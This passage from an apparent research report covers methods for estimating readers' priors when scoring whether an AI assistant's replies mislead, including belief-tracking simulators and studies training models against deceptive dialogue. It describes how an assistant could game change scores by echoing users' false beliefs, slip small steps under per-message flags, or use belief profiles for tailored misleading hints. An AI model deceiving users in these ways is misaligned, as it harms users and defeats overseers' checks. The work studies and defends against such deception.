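If the listener model belongs to the same family as the assistant that wrote the text, the two may fill gaps in the same way. Suppose the woman in the airline example is the pilot this time. An assistant that treats talking to air traffic control as proof of being a pilot might mention only that she talked to air traffic control. A listener from the same family would conclude that she is the pilot, and the text would get an excellent score. But by the table's figures, about 53% of human readers would still think the man was more likely to be the pilot.

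Listener models from different companies can share an assumption that many people don't if they were trained on much of the same text. GPT-4o and Claude, for example, both nearly always gave zero for the chance that a flight attendant speaks to air traffic control or that a nurse performs surgery. The usual suggestion of using a listener from another company may therefore miss a mistaken prior, although Selby and colleagues' finding that priors vary a good deal between models gives it some support. Disagreement between several models is a useful sign that a score depends on the listener, but agreement is weaker evidence that the score is right. A researcher who can afford only a few dozen human readers should give them some of the sentences on which all the models agree, because nothing else in the procedure would reveal a mistake there.

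## Estimating one user's prior from their history

A person who asks an AI assistant about the town's water may hold a belief far from the town's average. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people rate their belief in a statement, such as that companies generally act in users' best interests, before discussing the topic with a chatbot. Which statement a person rated explained only 23% of the variation in the ratings. The rest came from differences between people who rated the same statement and from noise in their answers, and a separate average for each statement would capture none of it.

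A developer can capture some of those differences by asking the user directly, reading the user's past conversations, or using answers from a survey or a long interview. Each method gives an uncertain estimate, which the developer then has to combine with a population prior.

### Where the evidence comes from

The assistant could ask the user how likely they think it is that the water is unsafe. That gives a probability for exactly the right claim, but users would soon tire of such questions, and being asked may change how they read the reply. A person's answer can also vary from one time to the next. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), 1,052 US adults answered the same survey questions twice, two weeks apart, and matched their own earlier answers only 79.5% of the time.

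Using past conversations takes no extra effort from the user, but a model has to infer the user's beliefs from their requests. *BASIS* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who sees an error about a missing module and asks the assistant to reinstall the package. The request shows that the programmer believes the package is missing, but reinstalling it doesn't help. The paper uses Bayes' rule to infer beliefs from what the user has seen and asked for, weighting each belief's plausibility by how well it would explain the conversation.

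Suppose half the readers in the town are convinced by the claim that the water is unsafe and half are sceptical, and a user once asked which filter removes lead. If a convinced reader is three times as likely as a sceptic to ask this, the probability that the user is convinced rises from 0.5 to 0.75. There is still a one in four chance that the user is a sceptic, who may have been asking for a relative in another town.

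The "three times" is a guess, because nobody has measured how often people with particular beliefs ask particular questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) addresses the same problem in inferring what users want, and says that trustworthy priors and likelihoods may not exist. It has one language model propose hypotheses about the user and another score how consistent each is with the conversation. Token probabilities could be used as the likelihood instead, but they often change with typos or the length of the text.

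Surveys and interviews cost more. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for a two-hour interview and a first round of surveys and experiments. Spending that much makes sense only if the developer can reuse the data for many topics.

### Combining the history with the population

Suppose people's beliefs about a claim, measured in log-odds, have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so about two thirds of people put its probability between 0.18 and 0.82. A model reads one user's history and estimates that user's log-odds at 2, a probability of 0.88. Such estimates typically miss the user's real belief by about 1 in log-odds.

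Partial pooling can estimate a single user's prior, as it can a small group's. Suppose a user's history gives an estimate of 2 in log-odds, with a standard error of 1, and beliefs across the population have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. If both the beliefs and the errors are normally distributed, the history gets a weight of 1.5²/(1.5² + 1²), or 0.69, and the population mean gets the rest. The estimated prior is 0.69 × 2 = 1.38, a probability of 0.80.

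The estimate moves towards the population mean because moderate beliefs are more common than strong ones. Among users whose histories suggest 0.88, more will be moderates whose histories happened to exaggerate their belief than near-certain believers whose histories understated it. Statisticians call this correction *shrinkage*.

The combined estimate still has a standard deviation of 0.83 in log-odds, so the user's real belief probably lies between 0.63 and 0.90. If the claim is that the tap water is unsafe, the true report about daily testing has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it adds 1.39 to the log-odds and raises the estimate from 0.80 to 0.94. The range becomes 0.87 to 0.97, so uncertainty about this user's prior makes little difference to their final belief.

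To measure the error of 1, the developer has to ask a sample of users what they believe and compare their answers with the estimates from their histories. The population mean also has to describe the people who ask about their water, not the whole town. If their mean log-odds is 1, the same history gives a prior of 0.84 instead of 0.80.

### How much a history is worth

Park and colleagues ran the largest test of long personal histories. An AI interviewer asked participants about their lives and their views on society, and the participants then took the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and circumstances. A language model read the material about one person and predicted that person's answers to questions whose answers it had not seen.

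The first version of the study reported that simulations based on interviews were 85% accurate, which *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains meant 85% of the rate at which participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. A revised version, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, gives the raw rates. With only demographic details, the model matched 60.4% of answers, barely more than the 59.3% it would get by always choosing the sample's most common answer. It matched 69.4% with the interview, 69.3% with the person's other survey answers, and 72.8% with both. Using both closed about two thirds of the gap between the demographics-only rate and the 79.5% rate at which participants reproduced their own answers.

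This is strong evidence that a rich history is informative about a person's other answers, though most of those answers are choices among options, not probabilities. Many of the questions also concern things that a life story tends to reveal. The interview contained the explicit answer to about one question in ten and evidence for inferring the answer to about four in ten. A two-hour interview about someone's childhood and politics may not cover other topics, such as the local water supply.

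A user's history on one topic may not help a model predict their views on another. For *HugAgent*, Li, Mo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras or zoning, and had models predict, for example, whether a person thought that more accurate cameras would raise or lower their support for surveillance. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 58.5% right from demographic details alone, 74.7% after reading the person's own answers on the topic, and 58.6% after reading their answers on a different topic. This suggests that a user's messages about zoning reveal little about what they think of the water.

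Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, used much less detailed profiles. They gave 12 open-weight models the demographics and personality scores of 341 participants, and each model rated statements about immigration or fuel as if it were each participant. The best model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.31 with the participants' own.

These correlations determine how much weight to give a user's history. If an estimate is the user's belief plus random error, its weight is the square of the correlation between estimates and beliefs. For a direct question, the weight is the correlation between two answers from the same person, because both answers contain error. In Park and colleagues' study, the correlation between repeated answers was 0.76 on questions with ordered options, and simulations based on interviews and surveys correlated with participants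 at 0.74 after a correction for noise. The table shows the results of using these weights when the evidence points to 0.88 and the population's mean log-odds is still 0.

| Evidence about the user | Weight | Estimated prior |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| History in the worked example | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Demographics and personality scores | 0.10 | 0.55 |
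| None | 0 | 0.50 |

The rows come from studies of different topics, and the table slightly understates the accuracy of the direct question if some people really changed their minds during the two weeks. Still, the last two kinds of evidence differ very little. A developer who knows only a user's age, politics and personality does only slightly better than one who uses the population prior. Asking a single question works better than a two-hour interview.

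### Predicting how the user's belief will change

Even if a model knew a user's prior exactly, it could still mispredict the user's belief after a conversation. Shen and colleagues gave four language models the full conversation and the participant's stated belief beforehand, and asked them to predict the participant's belief afterwards. The predicted changes in belief correlated with the actual changes at 0.38 to 0.46. The typical error was 20 to 22 points on the 100-point scale, about as large as the standard deviation of the actual changes. Adding the participant's demographics and personality scores slightly lowered GPT-4o's correlation, from 0.460 to 0.453, and raised DeepSeek-V3.1's from 0.384 to 0.424.

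Li and colleagues also found updates harder to predict than starting beliefs. Given a person's own answers, GPT-4o predicted their reactions to new information with 63.1% accuracy. Always giving the most common answer scored 58.2%, and people who retook the test scored 85.7%. Most of GPT-4o's mistakes about the direction of a change came from failing to detect whether the person's view had changed at all.

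In Proma and colleagues' experiment, the models erred in the other direction. Participants saw what others believed and could revise their ratings. The correlation between a person's distance from the group and their change of rating was about 0.32. Of the 12 models, 11 followed the group more closely than people did. A developer therefore can't apply one general correction to language models, because whether a model revises too little or too much depends on the model and the task.

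The Reddit forum ChangeMyView provides a harsher test, because people there post a view with their reasons and mark the replies that changed it. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies, one that had changed the poster's view and one that had not. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately. They were wrong in 41% to 46% of cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. GLM-4.7 mostly erred by rejecting replies that had worked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by accepting replies that had not.

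Some of that error may come from the labels, since a poster might have been half persuaded by a reply or never have read it. But the models had the poster's own account of the belief, which is about as relevant as a history can be. Their judgements also agreed with one another more than with the posters', so a vote among several models would not have helped much.

### Keeping an explicit belief

One response is to store the simulated user's belief as a number and update it after each message, so that a language model does not have to work it out again from the conversation. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) built such a simulation in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. They used a Bayesian network, a set of linked claims whose probabilities affect one another. For the claim that social media are making people stupid, a linked claim might be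 that short videos reduce attention span.

At each turn, a language model splits the persuader's message into separate arguments, rates how strongly each one supports the persuader's side, and identifies which claims each one is relevant to. The simulation then raises or lowers the probabilities of those claims, and the language model uses the new probabilities to write the simulated person's reply.

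The researchers compared the Bayesian network with real people, who reported their belief after each of GPT-5's messages, and with simulators that were just language models told to play a person. Another language model rated how human each conversation looked, out of 100. The Bayesian network scored 81.3, real people 80.0 and the plain prompted simulator 64.7. A simulator given the network's structure in its prompt, but no rule for updating it, scored 64.2, so describing the linked beliefs to a language model did not help by itself.

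If a simulator looks human to a language model, that is weak evidence that it believes what a human would. A more direct test compared each simulator's final beliefs with those of a held-out person who had started with similar beliefs. The average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian network, 0.145 for both prompted simulators, and 0.151 for a second real person. Moore and colleagues call this a pilot signal, and the differences are too small to choose between the simulators.

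The Bayesian network and the plain prompted simulator differed most clearly when the persuader only repeated that the claim was true or false. On a scale from 0 to 1, repetition moved the Bayesian network's belief 0.069 less than GPT-5's real arguments did, but moved the prompted simulator's belief 0.076 more. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition moved the prompted simulator's belief by 0.89, and GPT-5's arguments moved it by 0.003. A misleadingness score based on that simulator would be higher for blunt assertion than for a well-made misleading argument.

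The simulation still needs a starting belief. The study by Moore and colleagues shows how to carry an estimate of a user's prior from message to message and record how each message changes it. It does not show how to make that estimate, because the starting belief was assigned in some tests and copied from a participant in others.

### Beliefs that came from the assistant

That record matters because a user's history includes what the assistant has already told them. Suppose a user starts with a prior of 0.5 that the water is unsafe, and over a week the assistant truthfully reports that the council now tests the water daily, has hired a second chemist, and has ordered new filters. The user treats each report as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, but the water is safe.

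| Report | Belief before | Belief after | Change from this message | Change since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily testing | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.30 | +0.30 |
| Second chemist | 0.80 | 0.94 | +0.14 | +0.44 |
| New filters | 0.94 | 0.98 | +0.04 | +0.48 |

If the developer re-estimates the prior before each message, the report about the filters looks almost harmless. It would have raised belief by 0.30 if it had come first, but now it adds only 0.04. The calculation treats the user's 0.94 as a belief they brought with them, even though the assistant's earlier messages raised it to that level. A rule that flags only messages that push belief past 0.5 would flag only the first report.

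A series of messages can also change a user's belief substantially while each message stays under a limit. If a user starts at 0.20 and reads three reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, their belief rises to 0.33, 0.50 and then 0.67. No report moves it by more than 0.17, so a rule that flags changes above 0.20 would flag none of them, although together they take the user from doubting the claim to thinking it is probably true.

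Leaving the assistant's messages out of the history doesn't solve this, because the user's own messages will reflect what they learned from the assistant. After a week of such reports, the user may well ask about water filters. The developer can instead subtract the assistant's estimated effect. Suppose the history again gives a log-odds of 2, but the assistant has already mentioned the daily testing, which added 1.39. Subtracting this leaves 0.61, and shrinking that towards the population mean gives 0.42, a probability of 0.60. Adding the 1.39 back gives 1.81, a probability of 0.86.

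The developer needs both numbers. The 0.86 is the right prior for predicting the effect of the next message, because it is the best estimate of what the user believes now. The assistant's overall influence should be judged against the 0.60, which is the best estimate of what the user would believe if the assistant had never raised the subject. The subtraction depends on the accuracy of the listener model's likelihood ratio, and the effect of an error in that ratio will grow with every message the assistant has sent.

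A simpler option is to estimate the prior using only evidence from before the assistant first raised the topic, then score the whole conversation against that prior. For someone who has consulted the same assistant for a year, there may be no such evidence, and the developer has to use the population prior. The choice of prior may matter most in conversations that long. Moore and colleagues cite earlier work that connects chatbots with "delusional spirals" and with the entrenchment of beliefs that users already held, and neither would show up clearly if each message were scored separately.

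Asking the user after every message, as Moore and colleagues did with their participants, would track the belief directly. But repeated questions can distort the answers, just as asking before and after can.

### Telling users what they already believe

A text that repeats a user's false belief also gets a low change score, even if the assistant had nothing to do with the belief. Suppose a user is 95% sure that the safe water is unsafe, asks the assistant, and receives the reply "Yes, it's unsafe." If the user gives this reply a likelihood ratio of 4, their belief rises from 0.95 to 0.99, a change of 0.04. The same false reply raises an undecided user's belief by 0.30.

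The more accurately the developer estimates a convinced user's prior, the smaller the penalty for agreeing with that user. With a population prior of 0.5, the developer would still have recorded a change of 0.30. An assistant trained to keep change scores low could learn to tell users what they already think, and the personal priors would give it the information it needed to do so.

A level score avoids this weakness because it counts the final 0.99 however the user got there. The developer can also compare the reply with an honest alternative. If the assistant had said that the water had passed its tests, and the user thought this a quarter as likely for unsafe water as for safe water, the user's belief that the water was unsafe would have fallen to 0.83. The false reply left the user 0.16 further from the truth than the honest one would have, and this difference can be large even when the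 false reply barely changes the user's starting belief.

### Privacy and tailored deception

A list of someone's priors is sensitive even if each one was harmless to collect. A strong opinion about whether a drug works may reveal an illness, and opinions about immigration reveal political views. Users who talk to an assistant about their health also do not expect it to compile a list of their false beliefs.

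Researchers in this area handle such data cautiously. Park and colleagues have not released the interviews or the simulations built from them, and say they will not use either commercially. Proma and colleagues ran their models on their own machines so that participants' details did not go to an outside company. A developer with millions of users would have much more of this data and much stronger reasons to keep it.

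Less data may work nearly as well. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy on the survey fell from 69.4% to 67.1%, and when they replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, it was 68.7%. A developer could therefore discard most of a history after use, though a summary of only a person's beliefs is also the easiest form for a thief to exploit. By the weights above, asking the user one question about the topic gives the developer more information while collecting even less data.

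The same profile can be used to mislead. Pushing a reader's belief in a falsehood above 0.5 takes a likelihood ratio greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the reader's prior. A reader with a prior of 0.45 needs a ratio of only 1.23, which a passing hint might supply, while a reader at 0.20 needs more than 4. Someone with good estimates of these priors could choose the mildest hint that would work on each reader and skip those who would need a blatant one. Every text could be true and still mislead its reader with only a small shift in belief.

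It is uncertain how much such tailoring adds. Shen and colleagues review earlier work in which language models with minimal demographic information were markedly more persuasive than human debaters, and in which tailored political messages had mixed advantages over generic ones. Those studies mostly used thin profiles, which are weak evidence of a person's prior on a given claim. A developer's record of what a user has said about that claim would be much more informative, so the mixed results are little reassurance.

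Li and colleagues forbid anyone to use their benchmark to persuade people or target individuals, but a licence can't stop someone who ignores it. A developer can do more to prevent such uses by giving the estimated priors only to the system that scores the replies, not to the assistant that writes them. Training the assistant on those scores would still pass it some of the information, as the case of the convinced user shows. The developer could avoid collecting profiles of ordinary users by instead scoring the assistant's replies to paid volunteers who agree to state their beliefs.

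## How far a misleadingness verdict moves when the prior is wrong

Every way of getting a reader's prior leaves some error in it. How much the error matters depends on the text and on which score the researcher calculates from the reader's beliefs, because scores that sound alike respond differently to the prior.

### Three scores for the same beliefs

Take a false claim, such as the claim that the town's tap water is unsafe. Let *p* be the reader's prior on it and *q* the reader's posterior after the text. A *level score* measures how false the reader's beliefs are after the text. A *change score* measures how far the text moved them. A threshold verdict gives a yes or a no:

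$$\text{level} = q \qquad\quad \text{change} = q - p \qquad\quad \text{misleading if } q > 0.5$$

When the truth is one of several possible states, *p* and *q* are the total probabilities the reader gives to the false states before and after reading the text.

The report about daily testing raises an undecided reader's belief in the falsehood from 0.5 to 0.80, so the level score is 0.80, the change score is 0.30 and the verdict is "misleading". A reader who starts at 0.9 ends at 0.97, which gives a higher level score and the same verdict, but a change score of only 0.07. The threshold verdict can even label a helpful text misleading. If the reader at 0.9 sees a notice that they think is half as likely if the water is unsafe as if it is safe, their belief in the falsehood drops to 0.82, but the verdict is still "misleading".

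Researchers already use all three kinds of score, though rarely under these names. Madhyastha proposes a susceptibility score that is a weighted level score. It takes the reader's final belief in a claim and increases it when the reader has discarded a lot of prior knowledge. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues use a threshold for one test and a change for another. A language model passes the first if it assigns a higher probability to what a remark implies than to the negation of that implication. It passes the second if that probability falls once the speaker takes the hint back, for example by following "Some places nail them for tax" with "I think they all do that now". A high prior is enough to pass the first test but not the second, although a fall from 0.99 to 0.98 would count as a pass.

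### A score tested against human judgement

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, compared several scores with people's opinions. They had language models hold conversations in which one side knows the facts and the other doesn't. A seller tries to get a buyer to view a house, a nutritionist advises a patient, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two players bargain over books, hats and balls. The first three tasks each have five yes-or-no facts, such as whether the house has a garage, which the speaker can state, misstate or leave out. After each of the speaker's messages, a language model estimates what the listener believes.

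Two of the scores use these beliefs. Let φ be the list of true facts, written as ones and zeros, *b_t* the listener's beliefs after message *t*, and *n* the number of messages. The double bars mean adding up the absolute differences over the facts:

$$\text{deceptive regret} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\lVert b_t - b_{t-1}\rVert_1$$

$$\text{belief misalignment} = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \varphi - b_n\rVert_1 - \lVert \varphi - b_0\rVert_1\Big)$$

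Deceptive regret measures the size of each change in belief but not its direction. Belief misalignment is a signed change score, positive if the listener ends further from the truth. In one example, an honest seller talks to a buyer who starts out wrong about two of the five facts and ends up right about all five. Belief misalignment is −0.67, and the negative sign is correct for an honest seller. But the buyer's beliefs changed six times over three updates, so deceptive regret is 2, near the top of its usual range for this task. Abdulhai and colleagues point out that regret can be high just because the listener's prior was far from the truth.

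The paper's wording does not always match this formula. It describes belief misalignment as how far the listener's beliefs diverge from the truth after the conversation, which would be a level score. One of its examples also uses a level. A support agent dodges questions about a laptop, and the customer ends up believing it has all five features they wanted, when it has only two. The paper gives a misalignment of 0.6, which is three wrong beliefs out of five. The formula also depends on the customer's starting beliefs, and it would give zero if the customer had assumed all five features from the beginning.

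To check the scores, 20 people rated 60 of the conversations for deceptiveness from 1 to 5. Belief misalignment correlated best with their ratings, at 0.79, followed by deceptive regret at 0.74. Three scores in which a language model judged the speaker's messages directly, for instance by counting falsehoods, had correlations between 0.58 and 0.67. With 60 conversations, the 95% interval around 0.79 is roughly 0.67 to 0.87, so the evidence for preferring belief misalignment to regret is weak. The evidence for tracking the listener's beliefs instead of counting false statements is stronger but not conclusive. The raters judged the conversations, but nobody measured what a human listener would have believed before or after them. The raters' agreement with a score is therefore not evidence that the simulated listener's prior was realistic.

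Change scores are also hard to interpret without knowing which value means "no effect". Abdulhai and colleagues trained a Llama model with a penalty for belief misalignment, and it scored 0.11 on the house task, against 0.49 for the instruction-tuned version. They report this as a 77.6% reduction in deception. But they normalise the scores to run from 0 to 1, while the raw scores on this task mostly ran from −1 to 0.5. If the normalisation maps that range linearly, a conversation that left the buyer exactly as far from the truth as before would score 0.67. A score of 0.49 would then mean that buyers were, on average, better informed after talking to the seller. The training still moved the score in the right direction, but this uncertainty about the zero point makes the percentage hard to interpret.

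### From an error in the prior to an error in the score

A text adds the logarithm of its likelihood ratio *r* to the reader's log-odds, so an error in the prior log-odds passes unchanged to the posterior, however strong the text is. If a researcher assumes a prior of 0.5 for a reader whose real prior is 0.2, the prior log-odds are too high by 1.39. After the report about daily testing, the listener model's posterior is 0.80 and the reader's is 0.50, which is still a gap of 1.39 in log-odds.

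In probabilities, the same error can grow or shrink. The slope, which is how much the posterior moves for a small change in the prior, is:

$$\frac{dq}{dp} = \frac{r}{\big(1+(r-1)\,p\big)^2}$$

For the tap water report, where *r* is 4, the scores and their sensitivity are:

| Prior on the false claim | Level score | Change score | Threshold verdict | Effect of a 0.01 error in the prior on the level score |
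|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | +0.06 | Not misleading | 0.036 |
| 0.10 | 0.31 | +0.21 | Not misleading | 0.024 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.30 | On the line | 0.016 |
| 0.30 | 0.63 | +0.33 | Misleading | 0.011 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.30 | Misleading | 0.006 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | +0.07 | Misleading | 0.003 |

The level score is most sensitive to errors in the prior when the reader is sceptical. A small error is multiplied by about 2.4 at a prior of 0.1 and by 0.64 at 0.5. Precision therefore matters most for low priors, but people seldom have much practice in telling a 2% chance from a 5% chance.

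The threshold verdict changes at the *critical prior*, where the posterior is exactly 0.5. Setting the posterior odds to 1 gives

$$p^{*} = \frac{1}{1+r}$$

which is 0.2 for the report. An error that doesn't take the prior across 0.2 has no effect on the verdict, and one that does reverses it.

The change score peaks where the slope is 1, at a prior of 1/(1 + √*r*), or one third for the report. Near the peak it hardly depends on the prior. Any prior from 0.2 to 0.5 gives a change score between 0.30 and 0.33, although the level score rises from 0.50 to 0.80 over that range and the verdict changes. A researcher who knows only that a reader's prior is in that range can say with some confidence how far the report moved the reader's belief, but not whether the reader now believes the falsehood. The change score is more sensitive to the prior at the extremes. At a prior of 0.1, it rises by 0.014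 for every 0.01 increase in the prior.

These formulas assume that the listener model outputs a probability, but Abdulhai and colleagues' examples record each belief as 0 or 1. If beliefs are rounded at 0.5, the report's change score is 1 for a reader with a prior between 0.2 and 0.5, because the rounded belief switches from 0 to 1. The score is 0 for all other readers, including one whose belief rises from 0.1 to 0.31.

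### Are realistic errors large enough to matter?

In his urn task, Zihlmann estimated that people put a weight of 0.26 on an even split. With that weight, someone whose real prior is 0.1 would report 0.204 on a two-option question. The listener model would then end at 0.506 instead of 0.31, and the report on the water would count as misleading because of the question's two-option format.

Priors from language models can be wrong by more. In Vitali and Banaji's airline example, people's average prior of 0.22 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.07 differ by 1.32 in log-odds. A hint with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises people's 0.22 to 0.53 and Claude's 0.07 to 0.23, so the verdict depends on which prior is used.

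The verdict also depends on how fully readers use the prior they report. Madhyastha simulates nine types of reader, who differ in how deeply they reason about the speaker, how many similar examples they recall and how much of their prior they keep (β, from 0.2 to 50), and uses the variance of their final beliefs to predict how much people will disagree about a claim. Suppose two readers have a prior of 0.1 on the false claim about the water and fully trust the source. The reader with β at 50 starts from 0.11 and ends at 0.33 after the report, while the reader with β at 0.2 starts from 0.43 and ends at 0.75. The same text can therefore get opposite verdicts for two readers who report the same prior, even if both report it accurately.

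An error in the prior changes the verdict only if it is larger, in log-odds, than the margin between the posterior and even odds. The undecided reader, who ends at 0.80, has a margin of 1.39. For the user whose past conversations suggested a final belief of 0.94, the margin is 2.77, more than three times the standard deviation of 0.83 in the estimate of their prior, so the verdict is safe even though the estimate is rough. A posterior close to 0.5 has little margin, and a yes-or-no verdict there is little more than a guess.

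The formulas may also overstate how much real readers' conclusions depend on their priors. Bayes' rule leaves a belief of 0 at 0 and a belief of 1 at 1, so the slope of the posterior against the prior averages exactly 1 over the whole range for any likelihood ratio. Cremers and colleagues measured a slope well below 1 for the soup, as did Degen and colleagues for the marbles. If this holds for other texts, an error in the measured prior does less damage to a prediction of what people believe than the calculation suggests, but only because the listener model is partly wrong.

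### False statements, hints and omissions

The likelihood ratio determines the critical prior, so errors in the prior affect the verdict more for some kinds of text than for others. Abdulhai and colleagues' formal "naive" listener assumes that any fact the speaker states is true with probability 1 − ε. If ε is 0.05, a false statement that the water is unsafe has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05, or 19. It raises a reader's belief that the water is unsafe from a prior of 0.1 to 0.68. The critical prior is 0.05, so the verdict on a plain falsehood is "misleading" unless the reader was already more than 95% sure of the truth.

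Readers who already strongly disbelieve a claim are still an exception. A prior of 0.02 rises to 0.28, but a prior of 0.001, which might suit the claim that the Earth is flat, rises only to about 0.02. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that belief misalignment can understate deception when a sceptical listener resists changing their mind, and say that their rational listener avoids the problem. But a rational reader with a prior of 0.001 also hardly changes their mind. A score that measures effects on readers will always make a lie look harmless when those readers already know it is false, whichever prior the researcher uses.

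The naive listener updates only on stated facts, so when the speaker omits a fact, the posterior equals the prior. The change score is then always zero, and the level score depends only on what the reader already believed. If the assistant knows that the water has passed its tests and does not mention it, the level score counts the silence as misleading for a reader who starts with a 0.55 probability that the water is unsafe, and as harmless for one who starts at 0.45, though the silence changed neither reader's belief.

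The naive formula also treats a hint as an omission. The report about daily testing doesn't state that the water is unsafe, so the naive listener would learn nothing from it about safety. The listener would also learn nothing about the touchscreen from the evasive laptop agent, who never claims that the laptop has one. Abdulhai and colleagues could score that conversation only because they took the customer's beliefs from a language model instead of the formula.

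Silence can greatly change the beliefs of a reader who expects reassurance. Suppose the reader assumes that if the water is safe, the assistant knows of clean tests and would mention them 90% of the time, and that if the water is unsafe, there are no clean tests to mention. The probability of silence is then 0.1 if the water is safe and 1 if it is unsafe, so silence favours the false conclusion that the water is unsafe by a likelihood ratio of 10.

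| What the assistant does | Likelihood ratio | Critical prior | A prior of 0.1 becomes | A prior of 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that the water is unsafe, to a listener who trusts 95% of statements | 19 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Omits the clean tests, to a reader who expects to hear of them | 10 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Reports the daily testing | 4 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Omits the clean tests, to a naive listener | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

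The verdicts in the two rows for the same omission differ at a prior of 0.1. People differ in this way too. In the Stick Contest, Barnett and colleagues found that only some participants drew conclusions from the evidence a contestant held back. For omissions, an analyst must therefore correctly estimate both the reader's prior and what the reader expected to hear.

A prior can easily affect a judgement about an omission, as one of Abdulhai and colleagues' examples shows. A charity worker avoids mentioning that the charity has not yet helped 100 children and doesn't have the team that the donor imagines. Abdulhai and colleagues say that this led the donor to false beliefs, and they report a belief misalignment of 0.25. But the donor's recorded beliefs already included both falsehoods before the worker spoke, so neither contributed to the score. The 0.25 comes from two other false beliefs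 the donor held by the end, that the charity had high costs and that it was not planning a community kitchen, although the worker had talked about the kitchen throughout. That looks more like an error by the model reporting the donor's beliefs than a result of anything the worker did. A level score would have counted the two beliefs that the worker left uncorrected, but it would have counted them against any worker who spoke to this donor without correcting them.

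### What published analyses have tested

Few published papers vary the prior in a listener model and report how the conclusions change. Scontras and colleagues advise modellers who have no measured prior to run their predictions under several priors and show how much the choice matters. None of the misleadingness scores described here comes with such an analysis.

The closest thing is a result by Cremers and colleagues, who describe the predictions of the Rational Speech Act model as "extremely sensitive to priors". They consider a couple, Mary and Peter, who usually go out together. Asked which of several people came to a party, someone answers "Mary". The listener is choosing between two possibilities, that Mary came alone and that both came, and the speaker could also have said "Mary and Peter" or "Mary but not Peter", which take more effort. In the model, "Mary" makes the listener *more*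 confident that Peter came too whenever

$$\log\frac{P(\text{both})}{P(\text{only Mary})} > C(\text{Mary but not Peter}) - C(\text{Mary and Peter})$$

where *C* is the cost of each answer. With the costs they use as an illustration, 1 and 0.5, the belief changes direction at a prior of 0.62 that both came. The reason is that "Mary" would be a poor way to tell a listener who expects the couple that she came alone. A sensible speaker would add "but not Peter", so the listener takes the lack of this addition as a sign that he was there.

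Suppose that only Mary came. At the speaker rationality used in the illustration, a listener with a prior of 0.5 that both came moves to 0.33, closer to the truth, while a listener with a prior of 0.8 moves to 0.95, further from it. The same true answer would inform the first listener and mislead the second, so here even the sign of the change score depends on the prior.

Cremers and colleagues found no sign of this reversal in their data from people, and the models that fitted best allow "Mary" to mean "only Mary". So a listener model can have a critical prior with no counterpart in readers. The reversal can't arise in the trials example, where the speaker can say only "none", "some" or "all". "All" has no higher utterance cost than "some" and is more informative, so "some" is always less likely when all three trials succeeded than when one or two did. The reversal could arise if the speaker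 could also say "some but not all" at a higher utterance cost.

### One sentence, three readers

In the trials example, the sentence helps some readers and harms others through a different mechanism. Besides the undecided and optimistic readers, there is a sceptic whose prior is 0.90 for zero successes, 0.04 for one, and 0.03 each for two and three. Each reader assumes the speaker shares their prior.

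For the sceptic, a literal listener who heard "some" would give "all three" a probability of 0.03/0.10, or 0.30. A speaker who knows that all three succeeded therefore says "some" with probability 0.30/1.30, or 0.23. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.04 for one success, 0.03 for two and 0.007 for three, so after normalising, the sceptic gives "all three" a probability of 0.09. The scores below are for the false claim that at least one trial found no benefit.

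| Reader | Belief in "all three" before | After | Level score | Change score | Threshold verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.89 | +0.14 | Misleading |
| Optimist | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.17 | +0.07 | Not misleading |
| Sceptic | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.91 | −0.06 | Misleading |

The sceptic has the worst level score but is the only reader whose change score favours the sentence. They had thought it very unlikely that the drug had worked even once, and learning that it had raised the number of successes they expect from 0.19 to 1.57. The threshold verdict calls the sentence misleading for this reader, which wrongly attributes to the sentence what the reader already believed. The verdict makes the opposite error for the optimist, counting the sentence as harmless only because they were so confident to begin with, even though it moved them away from the truth.

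The direction of the change depends on which failures the reader had in mind, not on how strongly they doubted the drug. To see this, let the speaker assume an even prior, so that they say "some" a quarter of the time when all three trials succeeded. Let *z* be the share of the reader's doubt that falls on zero successes. If not all the trials succeeded, the reader expects to hear "some" with probability 1 − *z*, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the falsehood is

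$$\frac{1-z}{1/4} = 4\,(1-z)$$

The sentence lowers a reader's belief in "all three" whenever *z* is below three quarters. The value of *z* is 0.33 for the undecided reader, 0.10 for the optimist and 0.93 for the sceptic, so only the sceptic's belief rises. With this speaker, the optimist's belief falls further, to 0.71, and the sceptic's rises to 0.10, but each reader's belief moves in the same direction as before.

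Two readers can therefore have the same prior on the truth and move in opposite directions. Someone with priors of 0.03, 0.47, 0.47 and 0.03 is as doubtful about "all three" as the sceptic, but is almost sure that the drug worked at least once. The sentence lowers their belief in "all three" from 0.03 to 0.01. A researcher who used the two-option question, asking only whether all three trials succeeded, would record identical priors for both readers and give them the same score.

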